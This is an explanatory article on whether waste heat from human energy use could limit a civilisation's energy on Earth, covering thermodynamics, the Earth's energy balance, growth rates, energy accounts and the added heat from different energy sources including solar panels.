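# Does waste heat limit how much energy a civilisation on Earth can use?

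## The question and the physics it needs

Almost all the energy that people use turns into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, a planet has to be warmer. A civilisation that kept raising its energy use could therefore eventually warm its planet even if it emitted no greenhouse gas. The heat ceiling is the rate of heat release at which that warming reaches a chosen temperature limit. Climatologists, physicists and astronomers have been estimating it since the 1960s, often as part of an argument about something else, such as ice ages, nuclear power or population growth.

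Waste heat alone is currently nowhere near limiting how much energy a civilisation on Earth can use. People use energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight. The question of a limit arises because human energy use has grown for a very long time without a matching increase in sunlight.

### Energy, power and the size of a terawatt

Energy is what it takes to lift, move, heat or light something. It is measured in joules, and lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is energy per unit of time, and one joule per second is one watt (W). A 10 W lamp turns 10 joules of electricity into light and heat every second.

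World totals need bigger units. An exajoule (EJ) is a million million million joules, and a terawatt (TW) is a million million watts. Since a year has about 31.6 million seconds, a steady 1 TW adds up to 31.6 EJ over a year. Dividing an annual total in exajoules by 31.6 therefore gives the average power in terawatts.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, or 19 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, start from 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW. The 5% difference doesn't matter here because the other terms in the estimate are much less certain, so 20 TW is accurate enough. For a little over 8 billion people, that is a continuous average of about 2,400 W per person.

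People often confuse the terawatt, which measures the rate of energy use, with the terawatt-hour, which measures an amount of energy. Wikipedia's *Earth's energy budget* gives human energy production in 2019 as 160,000 terawatt-hours, which averages about 18 TW over the 8,760 hours in a year. If the 160,000 were misread as terawatts, it would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

### The two laws of thermodynamics

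The first law of thermodynamics is that energy can't be created or destroyed, only changed from one form to another. The second law is that heat flows by itself only from hot things to cold ones, and that every real process turns some useful energy, such as motion or electricity, into heat too spread out to do the same work again.

When a car drives on a level road, much of the energy in its fuel leaves immediately as heat through the radiator and the exhaust. The rest moves the car, which warms the air it pushes aside, the tyres as they flex and the brakes when it slows. By the time the car is back in its garage, all the energy from the fuel it burned has become heat. That energy is conserved, by the first law of thermodynamics, but by the second law nobody can gather it up and use it to drive the car again.

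Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) state in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that all the energy people use ends up as heat in the surroundings and then as infrared radiation to space, provided only that they don't store most of it for very long periods. They add that this follows from conservation of energy and not from inefficiency, which is right but easy to misread. A more efficient machine does need less energy for the same job, but all the energy it uses still becomes heat.

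The limit on safe energy use depends partly on the source of the energy. The physicist Amory Lovins (1973) therefore went a little too far in *Thermal Limits to World Energy-Use* when he concluded that it depends "not on technology or economics or politics but solely on thermodynamics". Heat from a nuclear reactor is new to the Earth's surface, whereas a solar panel mostly diverts sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Waste heat is all the heat that energy use releases, including heat from energy that first did useful work. Added heat is the part that the Earth would not have received without human energy use, and only this part counts towards the limit.

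### How the Earth gains and loses heat

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). The Earth intercepts it as a disc with an area of about 127 million square kilometres, so the total is about 173,000 TW. The share that the Earth reflects back into space is its albedo, for which the physicist Thomas Murphy uses 0.293 in *Limits to economic growth*. The Earth absorbs the remaining 70.7%, or 122,000 TW. Averaged over the whole globe, which has four times the area of the disc, that is about 240 W/m².

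Lovins traced what happens to 100 units of incoming sunlight, using the data of the early 1970s:

- Clouds, air, dust and the ground reflected 33 units. More recent measurements put this nearer 30.
- The atmosphere absorbed 22 units and the surface 45.
- The surface also took in 98 units of infrared radiation coming down from the atmosphere, which made 143 in all. It passed on 30 of them through evaporation and rising warm air, and emitted 113 as infrared.
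- Of those 113 units, only 15 escaped directly to space. Water vapour and other gases absorbed the other 98.
- The atmosphere radiated 52 units to space. With the 33 reflected and the 15 that escaped directly, this brings the outflow back to 100.

The natural greenhouse effect, which is the exchange of infrared between the surface and the air, keeps the surface at an average of about 288 kelvin (15 °C), although the planet as a whole radiates to space like a body at about 253 kelvin (−20 °C).

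Space is a vacuum, so no wind or current can carry heat away from the Earth. Apart from reflecting sunlight, the planet can in practice shed energy only by emitting infrared radiation. The Earth's interior is a much smaller natural source of heat than sunlight, supplying 0.087 W/m² according to Wikipedia, or some 44 TW, about twice what people use. Human energy use is about one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. If people keep adding heat, the Earth warms until its infrared emission has risen by the same amount.

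### Direct heating is not greenhouse warming

Greenhouse gases warm the Earth by making it harder for infrared radiation to escape, so that the Earth retains more of the Sun's energy, rather than by releasing heat themselves. Burning a tonne of coal releases heat once, and that heat soon escapes to space, but much of the carbon dioxide it produces stays in the air for centuries and traps heat throughout. Direct heating therefore depends on how much energy people are using now, while greenhouse warming depends largely on how much carbon they have ever burned.

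Today the greenhouse effect of human emissions is much larger than the effect of waste heat. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025. The IGCC brief for policy makers, from the same project, gives the total human effect on the planet's energy balance as 3.10 W/m². That is about 80 times the 0.04 W/m² that human energy use of 20 TW comes to when spread over the globe.

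Other comparisons give other ratios because they define the quantities differently. The Earth has already warmed in response to the 3.10 W/m² and so radiates much of it away, leaving a surplus of about 1 W/m² that is still heating the oceans, land and ice. The NASA scientist Norman Loeb (2026), in *Earth's Energy Imbalance*, added up that surplus since 2000 and found it 26 times as large as the world's primary energy consumption over the same years. Murphy calculates that the surplus is only about ten times as large as waste heat, but he divides human power by the area of the Earth's disc, while climate scientists state the surplus per square metre of the whole globe. If both are averaged over the whole globe, the ratio at present energy use is about 25, close to Loeb's.

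So waste heat does not explain the warming of the past century. Direct heating could still matter after greenhouse emissions end, because a world that ran on nuclear fusion would emit hardly any carbon but still release all of its fusion energy as heat.

### How long growth takes

Something that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially. If power use starts at P and grows at a rate g, after t years it is P × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718. To find when it will have grown by a factor k, set e^(gt) equal to k and take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides:

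t = ln(k) / g

At a growth rate g of 2.3% a year, energy use grows tenfold in t = ln(10)/g = 2.303/0.023 ≈ 100 years. It grows a hundredfold in two centuries and a thousandfold in three. Multiplying 2.3% by 100 years gives a rise of only 230%, to a little over three times the present level, because it leaves out the growth on earlier growth.

The formula also gives the average growth rate when the total increase and the time it took are known. Global energy demand has increased sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute. Since ln(6) is 1.79, the average rate was 1.79/75, or 2.4% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith give 2.14% for 1964 to 2024. Recent growth has been slower than either average. The Energy Institute reports 1.7% for 2025, while the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports 1.3%, after 2% in 2024. The astrophysicist Sebastian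 von Hoerner used a much higher rate in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975). He assumed 7%, the rate at which Western energy consumption was then rising.

| Growth per year | Basis | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Western energy use around 1970 (von Hoerner) | 10 | 33 | 66 |
| 2.3% | Round figure for the past century (Murphy) | 30 | 100 | 200 |
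| 1.7% | World, 2025 (Energy Institute) | 41 | 135 | 271 |
| 1.3% | World, 2025 (IEA) | 53 | 177 | 354 |

The time until energy use reaches the ceiling depends heavily on the growth rate and only weakly on the size of the ceiling. At 2.3% growth a year, doubling the ceiling adds 30 years, while halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait. Nachtrieb and Smith therefore emphasise artificial intelligence, which they think could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% to 15% a year and so cut every such time to a fifth. World totals do not yet show such a jump. According to the IEA, electricity demand from data centres rose 17% in 2025, but total electricity demand rose only about 3%.

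### Where the idea came from

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko (1969) raised the question at the end of *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth*, a paper about ice ages, citing a calculation he had published in 1961. He wrote that all the energy people use becomes heat, and that most of this heat is additional to what the Sun provides. By his estimate, it would rival the Sun's contribution in less than two hundred years at the growth rate of the time. The arithmetic holds, since growth of 5% a year from the 6.6 TW that von Hoerner gives for the early 1970s reaches 122,000 TW in 196 years. Budyko was interested in the ice, which he now expected to melt rather than advance. Lovins used the same physics to argue that plans for large amounts of nuclear energy were premature until scientists understood how the climate would respond to the heat. Von Hoerner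 set a limit of 1 °C of warming, calculated that this allowed 317 times the energy use of his day, and found that 7% annual growth would reach the limit in 82 years. If world energy use had grown at 7% a year since 1972, it would now be about 270 TW, but Mullan and Haqq-Misra, who redid his calculations with world data, found growth of only 2.0% a year between 1975 and 2015. They also point out that he overlooked greenhouse warming, the more immediate problem.

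During a seminar on climate change in 2007, Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Tufts University, wondered how long new energy sources would take to heat up a planet that otherwise relied on its Sun, according to Common Dreams' *Other Global Warming* (2009). He published his answer in the journal *Eos* in July 2008. *It's Not Just Greenhouse Gases, But Waste Heat as Well* (Venkataraman, 2009), a newspaper article, reported that the warming would arrive over the next 250 years even without a rise in greenhouse gases. His result depends on an economic premise as much as on physics. According to the blog post *Limits to Clean Energy* (2008), Chaisson drew on the theory that economic growth is tightly coupled to growth in energy use, and on the view that a healthy economy grows by at least 1% a year. Murphy made the argument in 2011 and again in *Nature Physics* in 2022, with a projection at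 2.3% a year that he offers as proof that such growth must stop, not as a forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith's version, from April 2026, sets the temperature limit at the boiling point of water, far above von Hoerner's limit of 1 °C. Physics alone cannot determine which limit to use.

### The order of the estimate

The first step is to estimate how much primary energy, meaning energy in the form in which people take it from nature, becomes heat. The energy's source determines how much of that heat is added heat. An energy balance then converts added heat into warming, and solving the same balance in reverse from a chosen temperature limit gives the ceiling in terawatts. Cities and data centres need separate treatment because the balance is an average for the whole planet. The next topic is efficiency, with lighting as the simplest case, because it determines how much people can do with a given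 amount of power. Once the ceiling is known, a growth rate can be used to calculate when energy use would reach it. The remaining questions are how a civilisation could raise or avoid the ceiling, and whether its energy use would ever grow that far.

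## How much of the energy people use becomes heat

About 94% of the primary energy that people use in a year becomes heat within a few years, most of it within a day. Nearly all the rest stays for longer in plastics, metals, cement and road surfaces, which release it as they burn, rust or decay. Only about 0.02% escapes to space as light or radio waves. Counting all primary energy as heat is accurate enough for an estimate of the heat ceiling.

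Many published figures are much lower, typically between 50% and 70%. They count only the heat released before the energy has served its purpose. The energy that serves its purpose also becomes heat, usually soon afterwards.

### From useful work to heat

Suppose a 1,500 kg petrol car drives 10 km at 100 km/h and burns about 0.63 litres of fuel, which contains 20 megajoules (MJ) of energy. RMI, an American non-profit, estimates in *The Incredible Inefficiency of the Fossil Energy System* that combustion engines are less than 25% efficient on average. At 25% efficiency, 5 MJ turns the wheels and 15 MJ leaves as heat through the radiator and exhaust within seconds.

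Pushing air aside takes about 3 MJ of that. Behind the car, the air swirls in eddies as wide as the car, which break up into smaller ones. In the smallest, viscosity (the friction between layers of air moving at different speeds) turns the motion into heat, and after a minute or so hardly any motion remains. The tyres take another 1.5 MJ, because rubber warms each time it flexes. The last 0.6 MJ is the energy of the moving car, which friction in the brakes turns into heat during a stop of about five seconds. The brake discs then cool over several minutes.

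A kettle turns electricity into heat almost instantly. Electrons flowing through the heating element collide with its atoms and make them vibrate faster, which is how electrical resistance produces heat. Warming a litre of water from 15 °C to 100 °C takes about 356,000 joules, which a 3,000 W kettle supplies in two minutes. The water cools over a few hours, and the warmth leaks out of the building within about a day. Any steam carries away some of the energy and releases it when it condenses, either on a cold window or in a cloud several days later.

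When someone hammers in a nail, a half-kilogram hammer head moving at 8 metres per second delivers 16 joules per blow, or 160 joules in ten blows. Friction between the steel and the wood and the crushing of the wood fibres turn most of this into heat at once. If half of it goes into a 5-gram nail, the nail warms by about 35 °C and cools again within minutes. The walls and the air absorb the sound as heat in about a second. The compressed fibres that grip the nail store well under a joule and release it as heat as they slacken over the years.

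A laptop that draws 50 W heats a room as much as a 50 W heater does, because almost all the energy it uses becomes heat. Whenever one of its transistors switches, a tiny charge flows through a resistance and becomes heat in less than a billionth of a second. Viscosity turns the motion of the air from the fan into heat within seconds. The screen gives off a few watts of light, which warms the walls and furniture slightly as they absorb it. The laptop's radio signals are also mostly absorbed and become heat. Stored data holds very little of the energy. The laptop uses 180,000 joules in an hour, while the electric charges that store a terabyte of data on a solid-state drive hold less than a hundredth of a joule.

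### Conversion loss and waste heat

In the car, the 15 MJ that never reaches the wheels is conversion loss, while the waste heat is the full 20 MJ. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, a study of how growing energy use would affect Earth-like planets, begin with a formula that covers only the conversion loss:

Q = (1 − η) × E

Here E is the energy that goes in, η (eta) is the efficiency, or the share of E that becomes useful work, and Q is what they call waste heat. They cite estimates that Q is typically at least half of E. Later they set waste heat equal to all the energy used, reasoning that the two are comparable for known energy sources.

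Their second step is right, but there is a better reason for it. A loss of "at least half" would justify the substitution only to within a factor of two. What makes it nearly exact is that the useful work, η × E, also becomes heat:

(1 − η) × E + η × E = E

The efficiency η cancels out, so it doesn't affect how much of the energy people use, E, becomes heat. If a share s of that energy escapes to space or remains in storage, the heat is (1 − s) × E. Using E as an estimate of the heat is therefore more accurate when s is smaller.

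If an engine's efficiency rises from 25% to 50%, the car goes twice as far on 20 MJ of fuel, but the fuel still produces 20 MJ of heat. Someone who confused the two quantities would use the formula for Q and conclude that it now produces only 10 MJ.

### What energy accounts measure

Energy statisticians follow energy through several stages. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data distinguishes four: primary energy; secondary energy, such as the electricity leaving a power station; final energy, which customers receive; and useful energy, such as the light from a bulb. Some energy becomes heat at every stage, and an energy-flow account adds up these losses for a country or for the world.

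The best-known accounts are Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Energy Flow Charts*, produced for the United States since the mid-1970s. They divide energy into "energy services", meaning useful output, and "rejected energy", which ends up as heat in the environment. The chart for 2023, reproduced in Penn State's *Current and Future Energy Sources of the USA*, puts total US energy use at 93.6 quads. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or 1.055 EJ, so this is about 99 EJ a year or 3.1 TW. Of this, 61.5 quads (66%) were rejected energy and 32.1 quads were energy services. Total US use was similar in 2025, at 96 quads (U.S. Energy Information Administration, 2026).

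The laboratory does not measure the energy services directly. It assumes an efficiency of 65% for homes and for commercial buildings, 49% for industry and 21% for transport. Multiplying these by the energy that each sector used reproduces the total:

0.65 × 11.3 + 0.65 × 9.3 + 0.49 × 26.1 + 0.21 × 28.0 = 32.1 quads

The four sectors together received 74.7 quads and rejected 42.6. The other 18.9 quads of rejected energy became heat before reaching them, almost all of it in power stations. If the laboratory assumed that transport was 25% efficient instead of 21%, about 1.1 quads would move from rejected energy to energy services, but the country would release the same amount of heat.

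The 32.1 quads of energy services also become heat, and some of them, such as the warm air from a household furnace, are heat already. The rejected share therefore understates how much energy becomes heat. Added heat depends on where the energy came from, so the rejected share doesn't measure that either. Better machines could not save all of the rejected energy, because the laws of physics make some of the losses unavoidable.

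RMI calculates that 606 EJ of primary energy entered the world's energy system in 2019. Producing and transporting energy used up 196 EJ, including 126 EJ in power generation. Boilers, engines and other devices lost another 183 EJ, leaving 227 EJ of useful energy, so 63% of the primary energy was lost. Stanford University's *Current Energy Landscape* puts the loss at 60% for 2023.

*A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower figure. In 2020, 72% of the world's primary energy reached users as final energy, and devices turned 65% of that into useful energy. Multiplying the two shows that 47% of primary energy became useful energy and 53% was lost.

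The gap between 63% and 53% comes mostly from the efficiency of devices, which is about 55% in RMI's figures. RMI's *Appendix The Incredible Inefficiency of Fossils* (2024) explains that the International Energy Agency publishes no statistics on useful energy, so RMI took the losses in devices from a database of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. Brockway and colleagues criticise that database for deriving some of its efficiencies from economic data. They used engineering data instead, but had data on how energy is divided among devices for only 24 countries and filled the gaps with data from similar countries. Their method looks sounder, though neither figure is precise.

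Brockway and colleagues also calculate the losses in exergy, which is the part of energy that can do work. Electricity is all exergy, but by their figures only 5% of heat at 20 °C is. A gas boiler that turns 90% of its fuel's energy into heat therefore still wastes most of the fuel's ability to do work. They found that 70% of the world's primary exergy reached the final stage and 23% of that became useful.

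| Account | Area and year | Measured in | Lost before the useful stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | United States, 2023 | Energy | 66% |
| RMI | World, 2019 | Energy | 63% |
| Stanford University | World, 2023 | Energy | 60% |
| Brockway and colleagues | World, 2020 | Energy | 53% |
| Brockway and colleagues | World, 2020 | Exergy | 84% |

Descriptions of these losses are often misleading. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's 2026 review, the energy think tank Ember states that two-thirds of the world's energy supply "is wasted as heat", which a reader could easily take to mean that the other third never becomes heat. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* describes roughly two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels as lost during combustion. But combustion turns nearly all of a fuel's chemical energy into heat, and the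 loss occurs afterwards, when an engine or a turbine can turn only part of that heat into motion.

Conversion losses have also grown more slowly than total waste heat. According to Brockway and colleagues, the world's primary energy use grew to 2.33 times its 1971 level by 2020, while the share that became useful rose from 29% to 47%. Conversion losses therefore grew to only about 1.75 times their 1971 level, while waste heat grew about as fast as primary energy. Counting only conversion losses as waste heat would miss a large part of the increase.

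Accounts also differ in how they count electricity not made by burning fuel. The International Energy Agency assumes that a nuclear power station is 33% efficient, so it counts each unit of nuclear electricity as three units of primary energy. This suits an estimate of heat, because the reactor releases the other two units as heat. For hydropower, wind and solar panels, the agency counts only the electricity. Some other methods count the fuel that a conventional power station would have burned to make the same electricity, and so include heat that was never released.

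### What does not soon become heat

Murphy told a reader of his blog, Do the Math, that he had assumed 100% of the energy people use ends up as heat. He acknowledged that light sent directly into space is an exception. The only other exception he could think of was the energy used to raise buildings and lift ores and oil out of the ground, which he judged to be very small.

He was right about those, but he overlooked the much larger amount of chemical energy in materials. Turning iron ore into iron removes oxygen from it, and part of the energy in the coal or gas used remains in the iron. Plastics contain most of the energy of the oil and gas they are made from. World energy totals include these raw materials, and Brockway and colleagues find that such non-energy uses make up 5% to 10% of the total.

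The estimates in the table below use round figures for recent world production and assume a world energy supply of 600 EJ a year. They show roughly how large each exception is, and some could be off by a factor of two or more.

| Where the energy goes | Assumption for one year | EJ | Share of supply | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | 450 million tonnes at 40 MJ/kg | 18 | 3.0% | Burning or slow decay |
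| New iron | 1,400 million tonnes at 7.4 MJ/kg | 10 | 1.7% | Rusting |
| Cement | 2,800 million tonnes of clinker (its main ingredient) at 1.75 MJ/kg | 5 | 0.8% | Setting, then slow reaction with carbon dioxide |
| Bitumen for roads and roofs | 100 million tonnes at 40 MJ/kg | 4 | 0.7% | Slow oxidation |
| New aluminium | 72 million tonnes at 31 MJ/kg | 2 | 0.4% | Very slow corrosion |
| Rock and ore from mines | 100 billion tonnes raised 100 m | 0.1 | 0.02% | When the material comes down again |
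| Radio waves to space | 5 GW transmitted, half of it escaping | 0.08 | 0.01% | None on Earth |
| Light to space | See below | 0.06 | 0.01% | None on Earth |
| Buildings | 50 billion tonnes raised 10 m | 0.005 | 0.001% | Demolition or collapse |
| Spacecraft | 5,000 tonnes in low orbit at 33 MJ/kg | 0.0002 | 0.00003% | Re-entry |

The figure for light assumes that outdoor lamps use 300 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, turn a third of it into light and lose a sixth of that light to space. Even if all 300 terawatt-hours escaped to space, that would be only 0.2% of the energy people use.

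Lifting a building's materials into place takes little energy. A tower of half a million tonnes with an average height of mass of 200 m holds about a trillion joules of gravitational energy, as much as the world uses in a twentieth of a second. When the tower comes down, that energy breaks up the structure and warms the rubble, the ground and the air. A satellite in low orbit also gives up its energy as heat when it falls back through the atmosphere. Only probes that leave the Earth for good, and any exhaust that escapes its gravity, carry their energy away.

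The stored energy in the table adds up to about 40 EJ, or 6.6% of the supply, but some of it is soon released. Perhaps a fifth of plastic is incinerated, often within a few years, and cement releases about a third of its stored energy in the weeks when it sets. Subtracting these leaves a little under 6%, so about 94% of a year's primary energy becomes heat within a few years. A low estimate would be 87%, which treats the highest figure for non-energy uses, 10%, as permanent storage and adds the metals and cement. This is too low because non-energy uses also include solvents, lubricants and fertilisers, most of which break down fairly soon.

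Two other effects bring the heat released in a year closer to 100% of that year's energy use. Steel and plastic made in earlier years release stored energy when the steel rusts and the plastic is burned. World energy statistics also usually leave out the heat released when water vapour in exhaust gases condenses. This heat adds about 5% to the energy of coal and oil and about 10% to that of natural gas, or about 30 EJ a year in total, which offsets most of the energy going into storage.

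The remaining uncertainty about how much energy becomes heat hardly affects when a civilisation would reach a limit. At 2.3% growth a year, a civilisation that released only 94% of its energy as heat would reach any given limit less than three years later than one that released all of it. At 87%, the delay would be six years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra's condition, that people do not store most of their energy for very long periods, therefore holds by a wide margin.

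### Can energy go into creating order?

One reader of Do the Math objected that people with perfectly efficient machines could use all their energy to create order, which would produce no heat until the order decayed. If people made things that lasted, the decay might take an eternity.

The objection wrongly treats order as a form of energy. Physicists measure disorder as entropy, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of an object and its surroundings cannot fall. Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, explains that every real process produces entropy and gives off heat or scatters matter. People can make an object more orderly only by increasing disorder elsewhere, usually by releasing heat. A machine that reduces an object's entropy by ΔS and expels that entropy as heat into surroundings at temperature T (in kelvin) has to release at least T × ΔS of heat.

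Freezing water is a simple example, since the molecules in ice are more orderly than those in liquid water. A kilogram of water at 0 °C releases 334 kilojoules (kJ) as it freezes, and its entropy falls by 334/273, or 1.22 kJ per kelvin. In a kitchen at 20 °C (293 kelvin), the freezer must release at least 293 × 1.22 = 358 kJ. A perfect freezer would need 24 kJ of electricity to create this much order, and all 24 kJ would warm the kitchen. A real freezer might use 100 kJ and release 434 kJ. If the ice later melts, it absorbs 334 kJ, and the kitchen is left with the 100 kJ that came from the electricity.

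The same applies to a whole economy. Herbert, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, describe the economy as an "island of order" that passes entropy on to its surroundings. They argue that gathering scattered material into a manufactured object takes high-quality energy and leaves waste. Some ordered objects do hold energy. Aluminium holds more than its ore, but the extra is chemical energy, which the table above already includes.

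Stored information holds even less energy. If the world kept ten zettabytes of data (ten billion terabytes) on solid-state drives, the charges storing it would contain no more energy than about three litres of petrol. The laws of physics set a minimum energy for some computing operations, and that energy also becomes heat.

### Reusing heat

Another reader of the blog suggested recycling energy instead of producing heat, and gave the example of cars that recover energy when they brake. Such a car stores part of its energy of motion in a battery and uses it to speed up again. The recovered energy still becomes heat at a later stop or in the air behind the car, but the car needs less new energy for its next trip.

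District heating works in the same way. It pipes hot water from a power station or factory to nearby buildings, which keep the heat for some hours before it leaks out through walls, windows and ventilation. The same amount of heat reaches the outside air, a little later than it would have from a cooling tower. Kümmel makes the same point about heat exchangers, heat pumps and power stations that supply both electricity and heat, because all the energy they start with eventually becomes useless. People also cannot reuse the same heat indefinitely, because it becomes cooler and so less useful at each stage.

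District heating can still reduce total heat if it replaces other fuel. Suppose a power station burns 100 units of fuel to produce 40 units of electricity, while homes nearby burn 50 units of gas in boilers to get 45 units of warmth. All 150 units become heat. If the power station supplies the 45 units of warmth instead, the boilers can stay off. Taking heat from a power station usually lowers its electricity output, here from 40 units to 35, so another station has to burn 12.5 units of fuel to make up the difference. The total is now 112.5 units for the same electricity and warmth, a saving of 25%.

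The saving depends on what the district heating replaces. If the homes had used heat pumps that deliver three units of warmth for each unit of electricity, they would have needed 15 units of electricity, which would take 37.5 units of fuel to generate. District heating would then save only 25 units of fuel out of 137.5, or about 18%. If people heated more rooms because the warmth was cheap, the saving would be smaller.

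## Which energy sources add heat to the Earth

Fossil fuels, nuclear power and solar power beamed from space add all their energy to the Earth as heat, and geothermal power adds most of it. Wind, hydro, tidal power and most biomass add almost none. Solar panels on the Earth's surface add heat by absorbing sunlight that the surface would have reflected. For each watt of electricity, a solar farm adds from about 0.1 W of heat on water to more than 3 W on bright desert, compared with about 3 W for a nuclear power station.

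### The added-heat test

An energy source adds heat to the Earth unless its energy would have become heat at the surface or in the air anyway, at about the same time. A delay of a few years or decades makes little difference, but a delay of a million years matters.

Coal, oil and gas hold energy from sunlight that plants and plankton stored over millions of years. If people left these fuels underground, almost none of that energy would come out on a human timescale, so all the heat from burning them is added heat. Uranium-235, which most reactors split, decays by itself, but so slowly that half of it remains after 700 million years. Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors would use, does not decay. All the heat from fission and fusion is therefore added heat too.

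Geothermal power adds heat, though the case is less clear-cut because about 44 TW leaks out of the Earth's interior anyway. A geothermal power station takes heat from a small volume of rock much faster than the flow from below replaces it, and most of that heat would otherwise have taken centuries or longer to reach the surface.

Water that falls 100 m down a river warms by about 0.23 °C as turbulence turns its motion into heat. If it falls through a turbine instead, the river stays slightly cooler and the heat appears where people use the electricity. The energy in wind also becomes heat, through friction with the ground and within the air, whether or not it passes through a turbine first. Tidal energy comes from the Earth's rotation, and if turbines didn't capture it, friction in shallow seas would turn it into heat within hours or days. Wood and straw give off the same amount of heat when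 they rot as when they burn. Peat is an exception because a wet bog can preserve it for thousands of years.

A solar power satellite would collect sunlight that would otherwise miss the Earth, so all the energy it beamed down would be added heat. Balbi and Lingam conclude the same about space mirrors that redirect sunlight to the ground.

Timing matters most for ocean thermal energy conversion, which runs a turbine on the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, assume that it turns 6% of the heat it takes from the surface into electricity. Generating each watt of electricity then takes 16.7 W of heat from the surface and sends 15.7 W into the deep ocean. They treat the return of this heat to the surface as negligible over the period of their projections, and so find a strong cooling effect. But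 the deep ocean exchanges water with the surface over centuries, so the method mostly delays warming.

### Heat per watt of electricity

A power station that runs on heat must release 1/η watts of heat for each watt of electricity, where η is its efficiency. At the 33% efficiency typical of nuclear power, that is 3 W, including the electricity itself.

The table applies the same reasoning to each source, using typical or assumed efficiencies. The figures leave out the energy used to build the equipment.

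| Source | Would the energy have become heat anyway? | Added heat per watt of electricity | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | No | 3 W | 33% efficiency |
| Coal | No | 2.5 W | 40% efficiency |
| Natural gas | No | 1.7 W | 60% efficiency, using both a gas and a steam turbine |
| Fusion | No | 2 to 2.9 W | 35% to 50% efficiency, before the plant's own electricity use |
| Geothermal | Mostly not for centuries | Up to 8 W | 12% efficiency; less if some heat goes back underground |
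| Solar power from space | No | 1.25 W | Receiver turns 80% of the beam into electricity |
| Solar panels on the ground | Partly | 0.1 to 3.6 W | Depends on the ground and the panels |
| Wind, hydro and tidal | Yes | About 0 | No change in the land's albedo |
| Biomass | Yes, within years or decades | About 0 | No change in the land's albedo |

Space-based solar power adds less heat to the Earth than nuclear power for each watt people use, because most of its conversion losses occur in space. It still adds more than 1 W of heat per watt used.

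*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) uses a simpler division. It counts no added heat from solar panels, wind, hydro or biomass, because these use sunlight from the same year. It counts all the energy from other sources as added heat. Counting no added heat is a good approximation for wind but not for solar panels.

### What solar panels add

Suppose that φ (phi) watts of sunlight fall on each square metre of ground. If the ground has an albedo of a₁, it absorbs (1 − a₁)φ. A solar farm with an albedo of a₂ absorbs (1 − a₂)φ. The added heat is the difference:

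(1 − a₂)φ − (1 − a₁)φ = (a₁ − a₂)φ

The electricity needs no separate term. It is part of the sunlight that the panels absorb, and it becomes heat wherever people use it. If the farm turns a share ε (epsilon) of the sunlight into electricity, its output is εφ. Dividing the added heat by this output gives:

added heat per watt of electricity = (a₁ − a₂)/ε

The strength of the sunlight cancels out, so the heat a solar farm adds per unit of electricity depends on how much darker the farm is than the ground it replaces and how efficiently it converts the light.

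*Photovoltaic fields largely outperform afforestation efficiency in global climate change mitigation strategies* (Stern, Muller and colleagues, 2023) provides measurements for a desert site. The site received 2,122 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of sunlight per square metre a year, an average of 242 W. The desert had an albedo of 0.38 and the solar farm 0.17, so the farm absorbed an extra 0.21 × 242 = 51 W per square metre. It generated 123 kWh per square metre a year, an average of 14 W. The farm therefore added about 3.6 W of heat per watt of electricity, more than a nuclear power station does.

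This is close to a worst case. The desert was unusually bright, and the panels were only 12% efficient and covered 43% of the land. Replacing them with 22% efficient panels, without changing the farm's albedo, would lower the figure to 2.0 W.

| Site | Ground albedo | Albedo with panels | Share of sunlight turned into electricity | Added heat per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 0.38 | 0.17 | 5.8% | 3.6 W |
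| The same desert with 22% efficient panels | 0.38 | 0.17 | 10.6% | 2.0 W |
| Grassland in Panama | 0.18 | 0.10 | 8.7% | 0.9 W |
| Grassland in Germany | 0.20 | 0.13 | 10% | 0.7 W |
| Lake | 0.101 | 0.082 | 20% (assumed) | 0.1 W |

The grassland figures also use data from Stern and colleagues. Farmland of similar brightness would give similar results. *Physical analysis of the environmental impacts of fishery complementary photovoltaic power plant*, a study of solar panels above fish-farming water, supplies the lake albedos. Water is almost as dark as a panel, so covering it adds very little heat.

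The albedo and the efficiency have to refer to the same area. In the desert example, the albedo is an average over the whole farm, including the gaps between panels, so dividing 0.21 by the panels' own efficiency of 12% would give 1.8 W, half the correct answer. For the lake, both figures refer to the panels alone.

Solar panels on a dark roof may add no heat. According to Science Feedback, researchers and planners usually assume that a panel has an albedo of 0.1, which is similar to that of many building materials. If the roof is darker than the panels, installing them slightly reduces the sunlight the building absorbs.

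The formula also slightly overstates the effect on the planet, because clouds and air stop some of the light that the ground reflects before it reaches space.

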